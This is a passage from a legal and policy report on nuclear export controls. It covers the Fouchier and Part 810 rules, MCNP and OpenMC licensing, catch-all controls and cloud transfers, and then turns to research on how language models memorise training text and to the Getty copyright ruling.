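The judges also refused to let researchers decide whether their own work was basic research. They thought that allowing this would undermine UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They acknowledged that licensing could delay publication and harm science, but gave non-proliferation priority.

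In the summer of 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam set this judgment aside without deciding whether either exemption applied. It reasoned that the government had granted Fouchier the licence without conditions, so winning the case could not have improved his position, and that the value of a ruling for future cases was not enough to justify one. It added that the government should never have considered his administrative complaint and that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case.

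Neither reading of the exemptions is therefore a binding precedent. Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on a biosecurity code for Dutch scientists, discussed the result in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). According to him, most people concerned still believed that such a paper needed a licence. A scientist who disagreed would have to go to court before applying for one. An official in another European country could follow or ignore the Haarlem reasoning when assessing a nuclear manuscript.

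The United States handled the same paper without using export law. It consulted a biosecurity advisory board, which first recommended leaving out details of the method and then, in March 2012, voted 12 to 6 for publishing a revised version. A licence requirement would also have been harder to defend under US export rules. Charatsis notes that the US Department of Commerce exempts "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Research with a practical aim can qualify, so the paper could have been exempt in the United States even though it was not exempt in the Haarlem case.

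### The US rules on nuclear technology and assistance

The US Department of Energy uses the same broad idea of research in its rules on nuclear technology, known as Part 810. The rules are based on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that bars anyone from taking part, "directly or indirectly", in producing special nuclear material abroad unless the Secretary of Energy authorises it. According to the department's guidance, the requirement applies to help with certain fuel-cycle activities, commercial nuclear power plants, and research and test reactors. It covers knowledge and expertise as well as paper documents and electronic transfers.

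Part of this overlaps with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls. The text that CustomsMobile reproduced in May 2025 covers technology for the development, production or use of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for the listed activities, and the Trigger List uses the same test. But the phrase "directly or indirectly" comes from an American statute, and it gives the department a basis for controlling help that isn't on the group's lists.

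Part 810 offers two routes to approval. Under a general authorisation, a company can transfer technology to a listed destination without asking first, provided that it reports the transfer and the transfer involves no sensitive nuclear technology. Any other transfer needs a specific authorisation, which is slower. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, the February 2015 final rule, kept Russia, India and China on this second route. The list of generally authorised destinations has had 51 entries since Thailand was added in April 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). That agency, part of the Energy Department, administers the rules.

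The 2015 rule also changed the legal status of public information. Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. Part 810* reproduces what appears to be the older definition, which covered material in books, libraries and university courses and at open meetings. It also covered information "made available internationally without restriction on its further dissemination", a phrase very close to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 exclusion. The older rules still applied to such information, but the department gave a general authorisation for sharing it. Since March 2015 the rules have not applied to it, as the National Law Review explained at the time.

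An American professor who emailed a published reactor textbook to a colleague abroad would have noticed no difference. The difference matters legally because a government can withdraw a permission more easily than it can extend its rules to something outside them. The 1986 text, which the Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* shows alongside the new one, had a section on revoking, suspending or modifying authorisations.

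The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* lists publicly available information, publicly available technology, and the results of fundamental research under this exclusion. Part 810 defines publicly available information as what the public can generally obtain without restriction. Technology counts as publicly available if it is already published or prepared for publication, or if it results from fundamental research. As in the Commerce Department's rules, fundamental research includes applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

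These American exemptions are wider than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's in two ways. They cover a manuscript prepared for publication, which the group's exemptions may not. They also cover some applied research, while the group exempts only basic research. Under Part 810, a university team could study how to improve a reactor pump and share the results with foreign colleagues, provided that scientists in the field ordinarily publish such work. The exemption would not cover a pump manufacturer that kept the same results confidential.

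The exemption also matters inside the United States. The 2015 rule applies to transfers to foreign nationals who are in the country, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy*. An engineer in Chicago may therefore need authorisation to explain a controlled design to a visiting foreign colleague, but can discuss a published paper with them without it.

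Part 810 covers only unclassified technology. Its exemptions would not have helped *The Progressive*, because the Atomic Energy Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data applies separately.

### MCNP and OpenMC

Reactor designers, hospital physicists and safety engineers need to know how radiation travels through matter, such as how much gets through a concrete wall. MCNP, a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimates this by simulating a very large number of particles one at a time. At each step, it randomly selects what happens to the particle, using probabilities from nuclear data, and then adds up the results. OpenMC, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in 2011, uses the same general method.

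US law treats MCNP and OpenMC very differently. The only distributor of MCNP is the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC), which the government founded in 1962 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The centre has sent out more than 23,000 copies since 2010, over 27% of them to foreign organisations, according to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (2024). Every user goes through export-control and non-proliferation reviews and receives a licence for one person, one version and one stated purpose. OpenMC's developers put its source code on a public website under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it.

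| | MCNP | OpenMC |
|---|---|---|
| How users get it | From RSICC, after review | Public download |
| Who may have it | US persons and citizens of countries on Part 810's list; some others, case by case, under restricted or cloud access | Anyone |
| Source code | Only with a stated reason; people who are not US persons also need government approval | Published |
| Passing it on | Forbidden | Allowed |
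| Position under Part 810 | Every version controlled | Fits the exclusion for publicly available technology |

RSICC requires system administrators who can open the MCNP files to hold their own licences, even if they never run a calculation. It forbids users to post the software or its manuals on the internet. It also asks users to describe their intended use in the first person, because officials want to know what each individual plans to do with the code.

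MCNP is clearly not in the public domain in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's sense, since its users may not pass it on, but that alone does not put it on the group's lists. The Trigger List covers software only if it was especially designed or prepared for a listed item, and people also use radiation-transport codes for medical doses, radiation detectors and spacecraft shielding. A government could argue that the parts of MCNP meant for reactor calculations meet this test, but the program as a whole is a poor fit. The software entries in the 2019 edition of the Dual-Use List concern programs and codes for particular machines and instruments, and none names a radiation-transport code.

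The American control therefore looks largely unilateral. The history of SCALE, a set of codes for work such as reactor physics and nuclear safety, supports this. In 2016 RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement* named only MCNP, its derivatives and RELAP, a reactor-safety code, as falling under Part 810. In February 2023 the Energy Department "asserted control" over SCALE, as RSICC puts it, and all versions moved under Part 810. The department could do this under its own rules, without waiting for 48 governments to agree on a new entry. The US Department of Commerce also has an entry on its control list, 0D999, for software that performs neutron and radiation-transport calculations. It uses numbers of that type for controls the United States applies for its own foreign-policy reasons.

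OpenMC is exempt from these controls because its developers published it, and the exemption applies regardless of how capable a program is. A critic could reasonably say that restricting MCNP achieves little while a free alternative exists. A defender could answer that MCNP has a longer record and that specialists use it as a reference tool for testing nuclear data. Neither point affects the classification. If Los Alamos published MCNP with the government's consent, the same code would become exempt.

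### A new synthesis of public facts

Morland and Fouchier both said that they had started from public knowledge. In 1979 the US government claimed that it could classify even public facts if somebody drew them together in a way that made them immediately dangerous. Warren showed some sympathy for this idea in his opinion. He noted that a writer needs skill to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. He recalled the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had used a photograph in *Life* magazine to calculate the yield of the first nuclear explosion, which was not obvious to other readers.

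Warren did not need to decide whether synthesis alone was enough, because he found concepts in the article that were missing from the public literature. The Haarlem court similarly found that Fouchier's team had produced new laboratory results that went beyond the papers they had started from. Neither court ruled on a text that only collected published facts.

Enemark argues that even a collection of that kind can add to the risk. It takes time and skill to gather scattered information and explain it clearly, so a good account makes the material more accessible. Fouchier and two colleagues had argued instead that people with bad intentions did not need their paper, because others had already published the methods widely. Both arguments are about danger, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's test is only whether the information is already available.

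Whether an exemption applies then depends largely on what counts as the information. Suppose an engineer reads forty published papers on heavy glass and makes a table of the densities they report. Every figure in the table is public, and anyone could produce the same table from the papers. The engineer then adds a note recommending one glass, at one thickness, for a company's new radiation shielding window, which is a listed item. No paper contains that recommendation, so it is new information and could be technology, even though all the evidence for it is public.

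This division fits what both courts found, though neither put it in those terms, but it leaves some cases hard to classify. For example, a table that omits thirty-nine unsuitable kinds of glass amounts to a recommendation, even if it contains no new sentences. The group's text gives no rule for such cases, and the same difficulty arises when an AI model combines public sources in an answer.

### Publishing as the act that needs a licence

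If information is not yet public, the government still has to identify something that the owner did with it. This was easy under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids anyone to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data. Warren held that these words include publishing in a magazine, so publication itself was the offence, even if every subscriber lived in the United States.

Export controls normally apply only when something crosses a border. The Dutch government applied its licence requirement to the transfer of Fouchier's manuscript from the European Union to a journal based in the United States. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that an author who published in a Dutch journal would formally not need a licence, although readers all over the world might see the paper within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had addressed that situation. The regulation's definition of export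 refers to electronic transmission to a destination outside the Union, but its definition of an exporter, as Charatsis describes it, includes anyone who decides to "make available" controlled software or technology. Putting a file on a public website, as developers do when they release model weights, could count as making it available.

Export licensing procedures are poorly suited to publication, even where the law allows their use. Charatsis asks who the exporter of a journal article is: the scientist who submits it, the editor who forwards it to reviewers in several countries, or both. The end user is even harder to name, since anyone may read the journal. In the Dutch case, officials treated Fouchier as the exporter because an author can withdraw a paper at any time before it is published. They accepted publication in a journal as the end use. The licence requirement gave the government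 time to weigh the risks before the paper came out, but repeating the process for every paper on a listed virus would take a lot of work. The European Society for Virology estimated that scientists in the Netherlands alone publish about 100 such papers a year.

Part 810 avoids most of these problems by exempting technology prepared for publication. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have no equivalent wording, so each member has to decide for itself whether such technology is exempt.

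## 2004 to 2022: catch-all controls and transfers by email, cloud and remote access

No control list could name every ordinary product that a weapons programme might want, so in May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a catch-all control. Many licensing rules at the time were also written for physical goods passing through customs. The group left most of this second problem to national law, and governments still differ on when a file on a server becomes an export.

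### The catch-all control

The European Union proposed the rule. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's consultative body confirmed agreement on it in Vienna in March 2004, and the plenary adopted it two months later in Göteborg, Sweden, according to a US State Department fact sheet. The plenary reached no consensus on President George W. Bush's more ambitious proposals, such as a ban on transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries without full-scale working plants.

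The catch-all control is now paragraph 5 of the Part 2 guidelines. Under it, governments should ensure that their law requires a licence for items that are not on the Dual-Use List if those items "are or may be intended", wholly or partly, for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". In the 2019 edition, published by the IAEA, that term includes researching, developing, designing, manufacturing, constructing, testing or maintaining any nuclear explosive device or its components or subsystems.

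Catch-all controls depend on the item's intended use. An ordinary office computer could need a licence if the buyer is a weapons laboratory, but not if the buyer is a hospital in the same city. The wording "may be intended" means that an official does not have to prove the intended use.

The definition also covers complete nuclear explosive devices, which are on neither list, so a government can require a licence for help with a weapon even if no listed item is involved.

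In another respect, paragraph 5 is narrower than the rules for listed items. Governments should refuse to transfer a listed dual-use item for a nuclear explosive activity, for fuel-cycle work outside IAEA safeguards, or where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to nuclear terrorism. Paragraph 5 mentions only nuclear explosive activity. Unlisted software for running an enrichment plant outside safeguards would fall under it only if a government could connect the plant with a nuclear explosive, although the phrase "in connection with" gives officials some discretion.

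It is also unclear how ordinary an unlisted item can be and still fall under the catch-all control. In its account of its own history, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, the group describes the 2004 decision as covering "nuclear-related items" that are not on the lists. Paragraph 5 does not require unlisted items to be nuclear-related. A developer of a general-purpose AI model could cite the history to argue that the model is not covered, but the text of paragraph 5 would give a government the better argument that it is covered.

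Members coordinate less closely on catch-all decisions than on listed goods. When one member refuses a listed dual-use export, it notifies the others, and they consult it before approving the same kind of transfer. For catch-all refusals, the guidelines only encourage members to share information. A buyer refused by one government may therefore find it easier to get an unlisted item from a supplier in another country.

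### What an exporter must know or be told

Paragraph 5 does not specify who must know about the intended use or how sure they must be, so each government settles this in its own law. In the European Union, Article 4 of the dual-use regulation applies to unlisted software and technology as well as goods. An exporter needs a licence once the authorities have informed it that an item is or may be intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. An exporter that becomes aware of such a purpose on its own must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence from exporters that only have grounds to suspect such a purpose. Britain kept a version of the regulation as domestic law after it left the Union.

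Suppose a software company sells an engineering firm abroad a project-scheduling program that is not on any control list. If officials inform the company in writing that the firm works for a nuclear weapons programme, the company needs a licence from then on. If a sales manager learns this from the firm, the company has to report it and wait for an answer. If the manager notices only that the firm will not say where it will install the program, the company's duty depends on the member state. If the company knows and suspects nothing, it needs no licence, even if the program ends up in a weapons laboratory.

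These tests suit a supplier that knows its customers. They are harder to apply to a developer that serves millions of users over a network, and harder still to one that publishes a file for anyone to download.

National catch-all controls also cover information outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition of technology, which requires a listed item. National officials agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005) that Article 4 covers every kind of technology transfer, including electronic transfers of unlisted items. The British government's guidance *Exporting military or dual-use technology* describes the definition of technology as "very broad" where weapons of mass destruction are concerned.

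The British end-use rules also apply to transfers that would otherwise need no licence. An engineer in Leeds can normally send a controlled drawing to a colleague in Bristol without a licence, but needs one if the drawing is for a weapon of mass destruction outside the United Kingdom. A British person who lives abroad also needs a licence to send such a drawing from there. People in Great Britain need a licence to give technical assistance for such a weapon to a person or place outside the United Kingdom.

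The European Union's dual-use regulation did not cover know-how that people carried across a border in their heads, so the EU dealt with assistance in a separate instrument in 2000. That instrument defines assistance as instruction, training, consulting services and the transfer of working knowledge or skills. Member states had to implement it through their own laws.

### From fax machines to shared servers

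The Nuclear Suppliers Group had covered unrecorded know-how since 1992, but national export laws were slower to cover electronic transfers. In 2000 the European Union defined export to include sending software or technology outside its territory "by electronic media, fax or telephone". A telephone call counted only if the caller read out the relevant part of a document, or described it closely enough to have much the same effect. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 gave the government a general power to control transfers of technology by any means. That power came into force on 1 May 2004, a few weeks before the Göteborg plenary.

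The European definition covered sending, but it was less clear about storing. A company that saves a drawing on a shared server has not sent it to anyone, although colleagues on another continent may be able to open it almost at once. Officials from the member states discussed how to apply the definition at several meetings in 2002 and 2003, and some wanted to add a reference to the internet. The European Commission answered that "electronic media" already included the internet and that the destination was one of the main things to establish.

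According to a 2005 Council of the European Union note, the officials thought that putting controlled technology on a company network could count as an electronic transfer if people outside the Union had access. They left open whether "making available" was legally the same as "transmission", and warned that treating them as the same could have far-reaching consequences for researchers and industry. They also did not decide whether publishing on the internet was an export.

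The Union's 2009 regulation resolved the first point by expanding the definition of export to include making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the Union (World Nuclear Association, *Adapting export controls on nuclear technology and information transfer*, 2019). The regulation that replaced it in 2021 kept that wording. Singapore's law also covers making technology accessible to a person abroad, so under either rule a company can export a file by giving someone abroad access to it, even if it never sends the file.

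### When a file on a server becomes an export

Under the British guidance, the need for a licence depends on where the exporter and the intended recipient are, regardless of where the server is. A company in Manchester may store a controlled drawing on a server in Ireland without a licence if only people in the United Kingdom can open it. If a customer in Brazil has access to the drawing, the company is making a transfer to Brazil, even if the server is in Manchester. If somebody outside the United Kingdom controls who can open the drawing, the company needs a licence for a transfer to that person's location.

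The rule also applies to the company's own staff. An employee from Manchester who opens the drawing in a Tokyo hotel room has transferred it to Japan, even if nobody else sees it. The 2005 European note treats employees abroad the same way and compares this to carrying a paper copy in a suitcase.

The British guidance and the European note agree on when an exporter needs a licence. If foreign colleagues will be able to open a file as soon as somebody saves it, the exporter needs the licence before the file is saved. If each foreign user needs individual permission, the exporter can wait to get the licence until just before it grants that permission.

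In the Netherlands, too, a controlled file on a private cloud becomes an export when someone outside the country gains access to it, according to foreign ministry advice reported by the World Nuclear Association. The licence application must name everyone with access, including any system administrators who can read the data. The server can be anywhere if the data are encrypted end to end and the cloud company cannot read them.

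Encryption has a larger legal effect in the United States. Since 2016 the Department of Commerce has not treated sending encrypted technology or software to another country as an export, if the data stay encrypted all the way and no third party can decrypt them. An American abroad may also open a file on a US server over a secure connection without exporting it, which a British employee abroad could not do.

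These Commerce Department rules do not apply to nuclear technology that the Energy Department controls under Part 810. The World Nuclear Association found in 2019 that the Energy Department's rules had no provisions on cloud computing and did not expressly approve encrypted transmission. The person making the transfer had to ensure that only the authorised recipient got the information. An American reactor company could therefore have clear permission to store its dual-use drawings on a foreign server, but not its reactor drawings.

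| Rules | What makes a stored file an export | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| EU note, 2005 | Possibly access from outside the Union; officials left the legal point open | Not covered |
| UK guidance, 2021 | Access by an intended recipient abroad | Helps prevent accidental access, but a transfer still needs a licence |
| Dutch advice, as reported in 2019 | Access by somebody outside the country | Allows storage on any server |
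| US Commerce Department, 2016 | Release to a foreign person | Encrypted storage or transmission abroad is not an export, on conditions |
| US Energy Department, as of 2019 | No specific cloud rule | No express permission |

### Receiving, viewing and running

A person abroad can use a file on a server in several ways, and the law is clearest when they download a copy. The information is then stored on a machine in another country, much like a drawing sent there by post.

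Under the British guidance, viewing controlled technology can count as a transfer even if the viewer keeps no copy. An engineer who shares a screen during a video call needs a licence if the slides contain controlled technology and somebody abroad is watching. So does a company whose foreign security testers are likely to read controlled documents while testing its network. If an overseas help desk takes over an employee's laptop to fix a fault, the employee should first close any controlled drawing. This approach makes sense for technology because it is information, and a person who reads a dimension on a screen can write it down.

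A user who runs a program remotely receives no software in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's sense. The user sends figures to a server, which runs the program and sends back the result, so the user never receives the program or the medium that holds it.

The European wording is ambiguous about a company that lets a foreign customer run its program. In ordinary language, the company has made software available in electronic form, but the phrase could also cover only cases where the customer can obtain the program itself. The British guidance concerns technology and does not directly address software, though its example about maintenance work depends on whether a person abroad can review the controlled material. Someone who sees only a program's results cannot review the program. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2018) observed that cloud computing has raised difficult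 questions about whether, how and when transfer controls apply.

A company that makes high-density radiation shielding windows could put an online price calculator on a server in Manchester, using figures from an unpublished production drawing. A hospital in Brazil enters a window size and receives a price. The hospital does not see the drawing, and the price is not technology because it is not specific information for making a window. If the company changes the calculator to return the manufacturing tolerances as well, the answer contains technology, and the company is sending it to Brazil. The program stays in Manchester in both cases, so the answer has to be classified separately from the program. The same is true of closed AI models, whose users receive answers but no weights.

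A government may still choose to control remote use of software. The United States, for example, decides case by case which foreign users may have cloud access to MCNP. If a government cannot treat remote use as an export of software, it might try to treat it as technical assistance, particularly if it has told the supplier that the customer works for a weapons programme.

### The nuclear industry's complaint

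Nuclear companies routinely share information across borders. Plant operators exchange safety and performance data through the World Association of Nuclear Operators and through groups of owners with the same type of reactor. A power station project may involve designers, component makers and financiers in several countries, all working from one digital model of the plant. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, argued in a paper for a meeting with the Nuclear Suppliers Group that export control rules date from a time when companies sent blueprints directly to an authorised person at a known address. European rules still required a licence to specify the recipient and the destination, and national authorities interpreted these rules differently.

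Nuclear controls add to this burden because they are broader. For most dual-use goods, including those on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Dual-Use List, the EU regulation controls only technology that is "required", meaning the part peculiarly responsible for a product's controlled performance. In an example from the British guidance, an electronic converter works over an unusually wide range of temperatures, but its production method is not controlled if the manufacturer makes the ordinary version in the same way. For goods in the nuclear category, however, the regulation controls all technology "directly associated" with them. A reactor company therefore has to license more documents than a maker of equally complex dual-use equipment.

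The association wanted governments to give more weight to who receives information and what it contains, and less to where it goes. It said that ending controls on technical data would be irresponsible. Under its proposal, data in the cloud would count as exported only when a third party from another country opened it, provided that the company encrypted the data, graded it by sensitivity and controlled access. Information needed to run a reactor safely would be exempt if the plant operator and the supplier had sound compliance systems. Individual licences would remain for the most sensitive transfers, such as enrichment and reprocessing equipment.

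In the account that the IAEA circulated in 2026, the suppliers' general answer is that "cooperation is the principle and restrictions are the exception". They point out that they have refused listed items to few parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-proliferation, nuclear technology and peaceful uses*, also report the argument that clear conditions make peaceful cooperation easier because they make trade more predictable for buyers and sellers.

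The industry complains mainly about delay and paperwork for transfers that officials would approve anyway, so the low number of refusals does not fully address its complaint. General licences address it better because they let a company make a whole class of transfers without applying for each one. Both Britain and the European Union allow their use for electronic transfers.

Governments have reasons to keep asking about location as well. A trusted company's foreign branch is subject to its host country's laws, and its staff may be able to pass information to others there. The association's proposal would rely more on companies to control access themselves, so it would work only if officials could check that they did.

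Many developing countries object more broadly, arguing that export controls infringe their right under the treaty to nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Maletta and colleagues recount that China, itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, submitted UN General Assembly resolutions on this subject, which passed with increasing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

### How officials find an electronic transfer

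Drawings sent by email don't pass through customs. European officials concluded in the 2005 note that border checks could not work for electronic transfers, and that companies would have to do much of the policing themselves. Authorities with a legal mandate can intercept communications in some cases, but many of the most successful investigations had begun with a tip-off about an illegal transfer.

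Most routine checking takes place through audits. According to the Council of the European Union note, auditors need legal powers to enter business premises, demand information, inspect documents and search the company's computer network. They first look for signs that a company is likely to make electronic transfers, such as selling controlled software, offering password-protected downloads, or sending engineers abroad to install equipment and train customers.

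The auditors then compare different records of the same business. An engineer's travel report may show that a foreign customer received the technical support promised in a service contract. Invoices help auditors trace paid transfers, while internal accounts can reveal help that a company gave its own foreign branch for free. Server logs can show who opened a file and from where, although auditors may need a specialist to read them.

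Companies in the European Union had to keep records of their transfers for at least three years. The records had to identify the technology, the dates and the end user, but companies did not have to save every email about a transfer. British inspectors ask for similar details, including the control-list entry and the name of the person in the company who made the transfer. Such a log works well for a drawing, which has the same contents whoever opens it, but less well for a program that writes a new answer to each request, because an auditor would need the answer itself to know whether it contained technology.

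The World Nuclear Association argued that cloud systems can make auditing easier because a company can track and record every access, whereas an employee can carry a paper drawing out in a briefcase. But these records cover only transfers made through the system, so they would not include an engineer describing the drawing to a foreign colleague over dinner.

### The 2025 paper on intangible transfers

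According to Mondaq's *Export compliance for Canadian aerospace defence*, recent guidance from Canada's foreign ministry reflects closer scrutiny of electronic transfers of technical data, especially through cloud services. At its plenary in Cape Town in July 2025, the Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed a paper on good practices for intangible transfers developed by several member governments. The group published the paper so that other countries could use it too.

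The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes the paper on its *Good Practices* page as an overview of practical measures and key considerations for limiting unlicensed transfers of sensitive technology. The description mentions neither AI nor cloud storage. The paper's stated subject is technology that the group already controls, and a good-practice paper does not amend the guidelines. A licensing officer could use it to decide how to supervise a company's electronic transfers, but would still have to determine under the existing definitions whether an AI model or its answer contains anything that is controlled.

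## 2022 to 2026: whether a trained model contains specific nuclear information

An official cannot tell by reading a file of weights whether it contains specific information required for a listed item. Researchers test what weights contain by trying to extract known texts from them. They have found that weights can contain a particular book almost word for word, but contain little of most books. This research mainly used novels, encyclopaedia articles and song lyrics, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear documents.

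### How a model comes to repeat a text

A language model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each adjustment of its weights in training makes the real next token slightly more likely, and most of what the model learns this way is general. For example, after "before opening the pump, switch off the", a well-trained model will favour "power" or "motor" whether or not that sentence was in its training data.

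If a passage appears many times in the training data, the adjustments for it may add up until each of its tokens is almost certain to follow the ones before it. A user who types the opening words then gets the rest of the passage one token at a time, as each token prompts the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) note in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that researchers do not fully understand why models retain some texts in this way and not others.

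The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token a 90% chance, its chance of getting 50 in a row right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and its chance of getting 100 right is about 0.003%. Ordinary prose allows many reasonable choices at each step, so a model that merely writes well will almost never produce somebody else's long passage word for word.

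Researchers distinguish memorisation, where a model's weights store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces that text in an output. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum for proving either one as a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

A model can use general competence to produce accurate text that it has not memorised. If it was trained on many documents about radiation and glass, it may write a correct paragraph about shielding windows that resembles nothing in its training data. It can also produce a real quotation that it never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which researchers searched for a short prompt that would make a model output a famous line by the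 hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The method worked, but it worked equally well for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. An output that contains controlled information therefore does not by itself show that the information is stored in the weights.

### 200 books and 14 open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models to measure how much of 200 books each had memorised. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including works by authors who were suing Meta and a mix of famous and obscure titles.

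The researchers cut each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new window every ten characters. They used the first 50 tokens of each window as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in a thousand attempts. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the probability in a single run, so the researchers did not have to make the thousand attempts.

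Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, had memorised perhaps 0.6% of the passages in Books3 on average. But extractable passages covered about 96% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, and 43% of the novel lay in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Extractable passages covered less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

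The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and kept feeding its own text back to it as the prompt. It generated a near-exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They intervened only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, by typing the next chapter heading.

To rule out lucky matches, the researchers ran the same test on books that the models had not trained on. From a book outside the training data of Microsoft's Phi 4, the test extracted only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which the model had probably learned elsewhere. From a novel published in 2025, after the Llama models' training had ended, it extracted little except the copyright notice. The most likely passage from the novel itself had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being generated.

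An average memorisation rate is of little use to a licensing officer, because a model that has memorised 0.6% of its training text might have memorised all of one controlled manual or none of it. Each document needs a separate test on each model, since models of similar size from different companies had memorised very different amounts of the same book.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that general-purpose models hold much unpublished nuclear material. The memorised passages often appeared in many places. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that are widely quoted online. By the same logic, a model is more likely to have memorised a reactor textbook copied on hundreds of websites than a drawing held only in one company's archive. Export controls exempt the textbook because it is in the public domain,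 so they exempt the kind of nuclear text that a general-purpose model is most likely to have memorised.

This pattern has exceptions. Many websites may repost a leaked document, and it is uncertain whether the public-domain exemption covers it. A company may also train a model on its own unpublished manuals, as in the pump maker example, and repeat them often enough for the model to memorise them.

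A low result does not prove that the text is absent, either. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% when they gave the model 800 tokens of the preceding text.

Closed models also memorise training text, but outsiders find this harder to measure. Cooper explains that chatbots trained to hold conversations rarely emit training text in response to the standard prompts. Further training can undo this. In 2024 the researcher Javier Rando trained ChatGPT further through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training data.

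### When a match is evidence

Some published figures on memorisation are unreliable. Cooper mainly criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that further training let models reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Its researchers had another model summarise each excerpt of a book to about half its length. They then asked the model under test to expand each summary 100 times in the author's style, and counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book.

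A run of words such as "two cups on the table" could match by coincidence, particularly because the researchers generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains. Some of the wording may also have come from the summaries. Cooper accepts that the paper found some genuine extracts hundreds of words long, but not that its results support the headline figure.

Someone testing a model for nuclear technology could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an inspector summarises a confidential maintenance procedure, asks a model to write it out in full, and recognises the result. Most of the content may have come from the inspector's summary.

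To avoid this, Cooper and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper that researchers always run the same test on comparable text that was not in the model's training data. They did this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, the model produced the next ten tokens exactly in about 7.5% of cases, compared with about 1.8% for comparable passages outside its training data. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore have been good guesses.

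The pump company could apply this method to its own model. It would take a passage from a manual that it used in training and 99 similar passages from manuals that it wrote later, then score each by how likely the model is to produce it. If *k* of the *N* unseen passages score at least as high as the trained one, the test result is (1 + *k*) / (*N* + 1). If none of the 99 does, the result is 1/100, which means that an unseen passage would score this well at most one time in a hundred. Standard safety warnings appear in every manual, so they would score highly in both groups and would not help distinguish the trained passage from the unseen ones.

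But specific information can be much shorter than 50 tokens. The most valuable part of a drawing may be a single tolerance, and a model might guess one number correctly. A tester could compare the probability the model gives the true figure with the probabilities it gives plausible wrong ones, but would have to allow for the number of figures tested. Testing a thousand figures that the model had never seen, with a 1% error rate for each, would produce about ten false alarms on average.

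The method can also detect memorised text that no user could extract. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a probability above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹ was evidence of memorisation. No user could run the model often enough to see a passage with a probability that low. Only someone who already has the passage can detect that the model memorised it, and a foreign buyer without the manual could not recover it. The 2026 paper therefore uses the term "extractable memorization" only for text that a model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts.

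### The Getty and GEMA rulings

In copyright suits against AI developers, courts have had to decide whether a model's weights contain a copyrighted work. In November 2025, two courts gave apparently opposite answers within a week.

The first case, in London, concerned Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion. The picture agency Getty Images said that Stability had trained it on Getty's photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped a key part of its case after admitting it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). It still claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by importing and distributing the finished model. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal information service of the Council of Europe, Getty had to show, among other things, that the model was an "infringing copy".

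The High Court rejected Getty's argument that training on its pictures was enough to make the weights an infringing copy. According to Mills & Reeve, a law firm, a model or other intangible article can be an infringing copy only if it stores an actual copy of a work. In her judgment of 4 November, Justice Joanna Smith found that the weights stored no copies and described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

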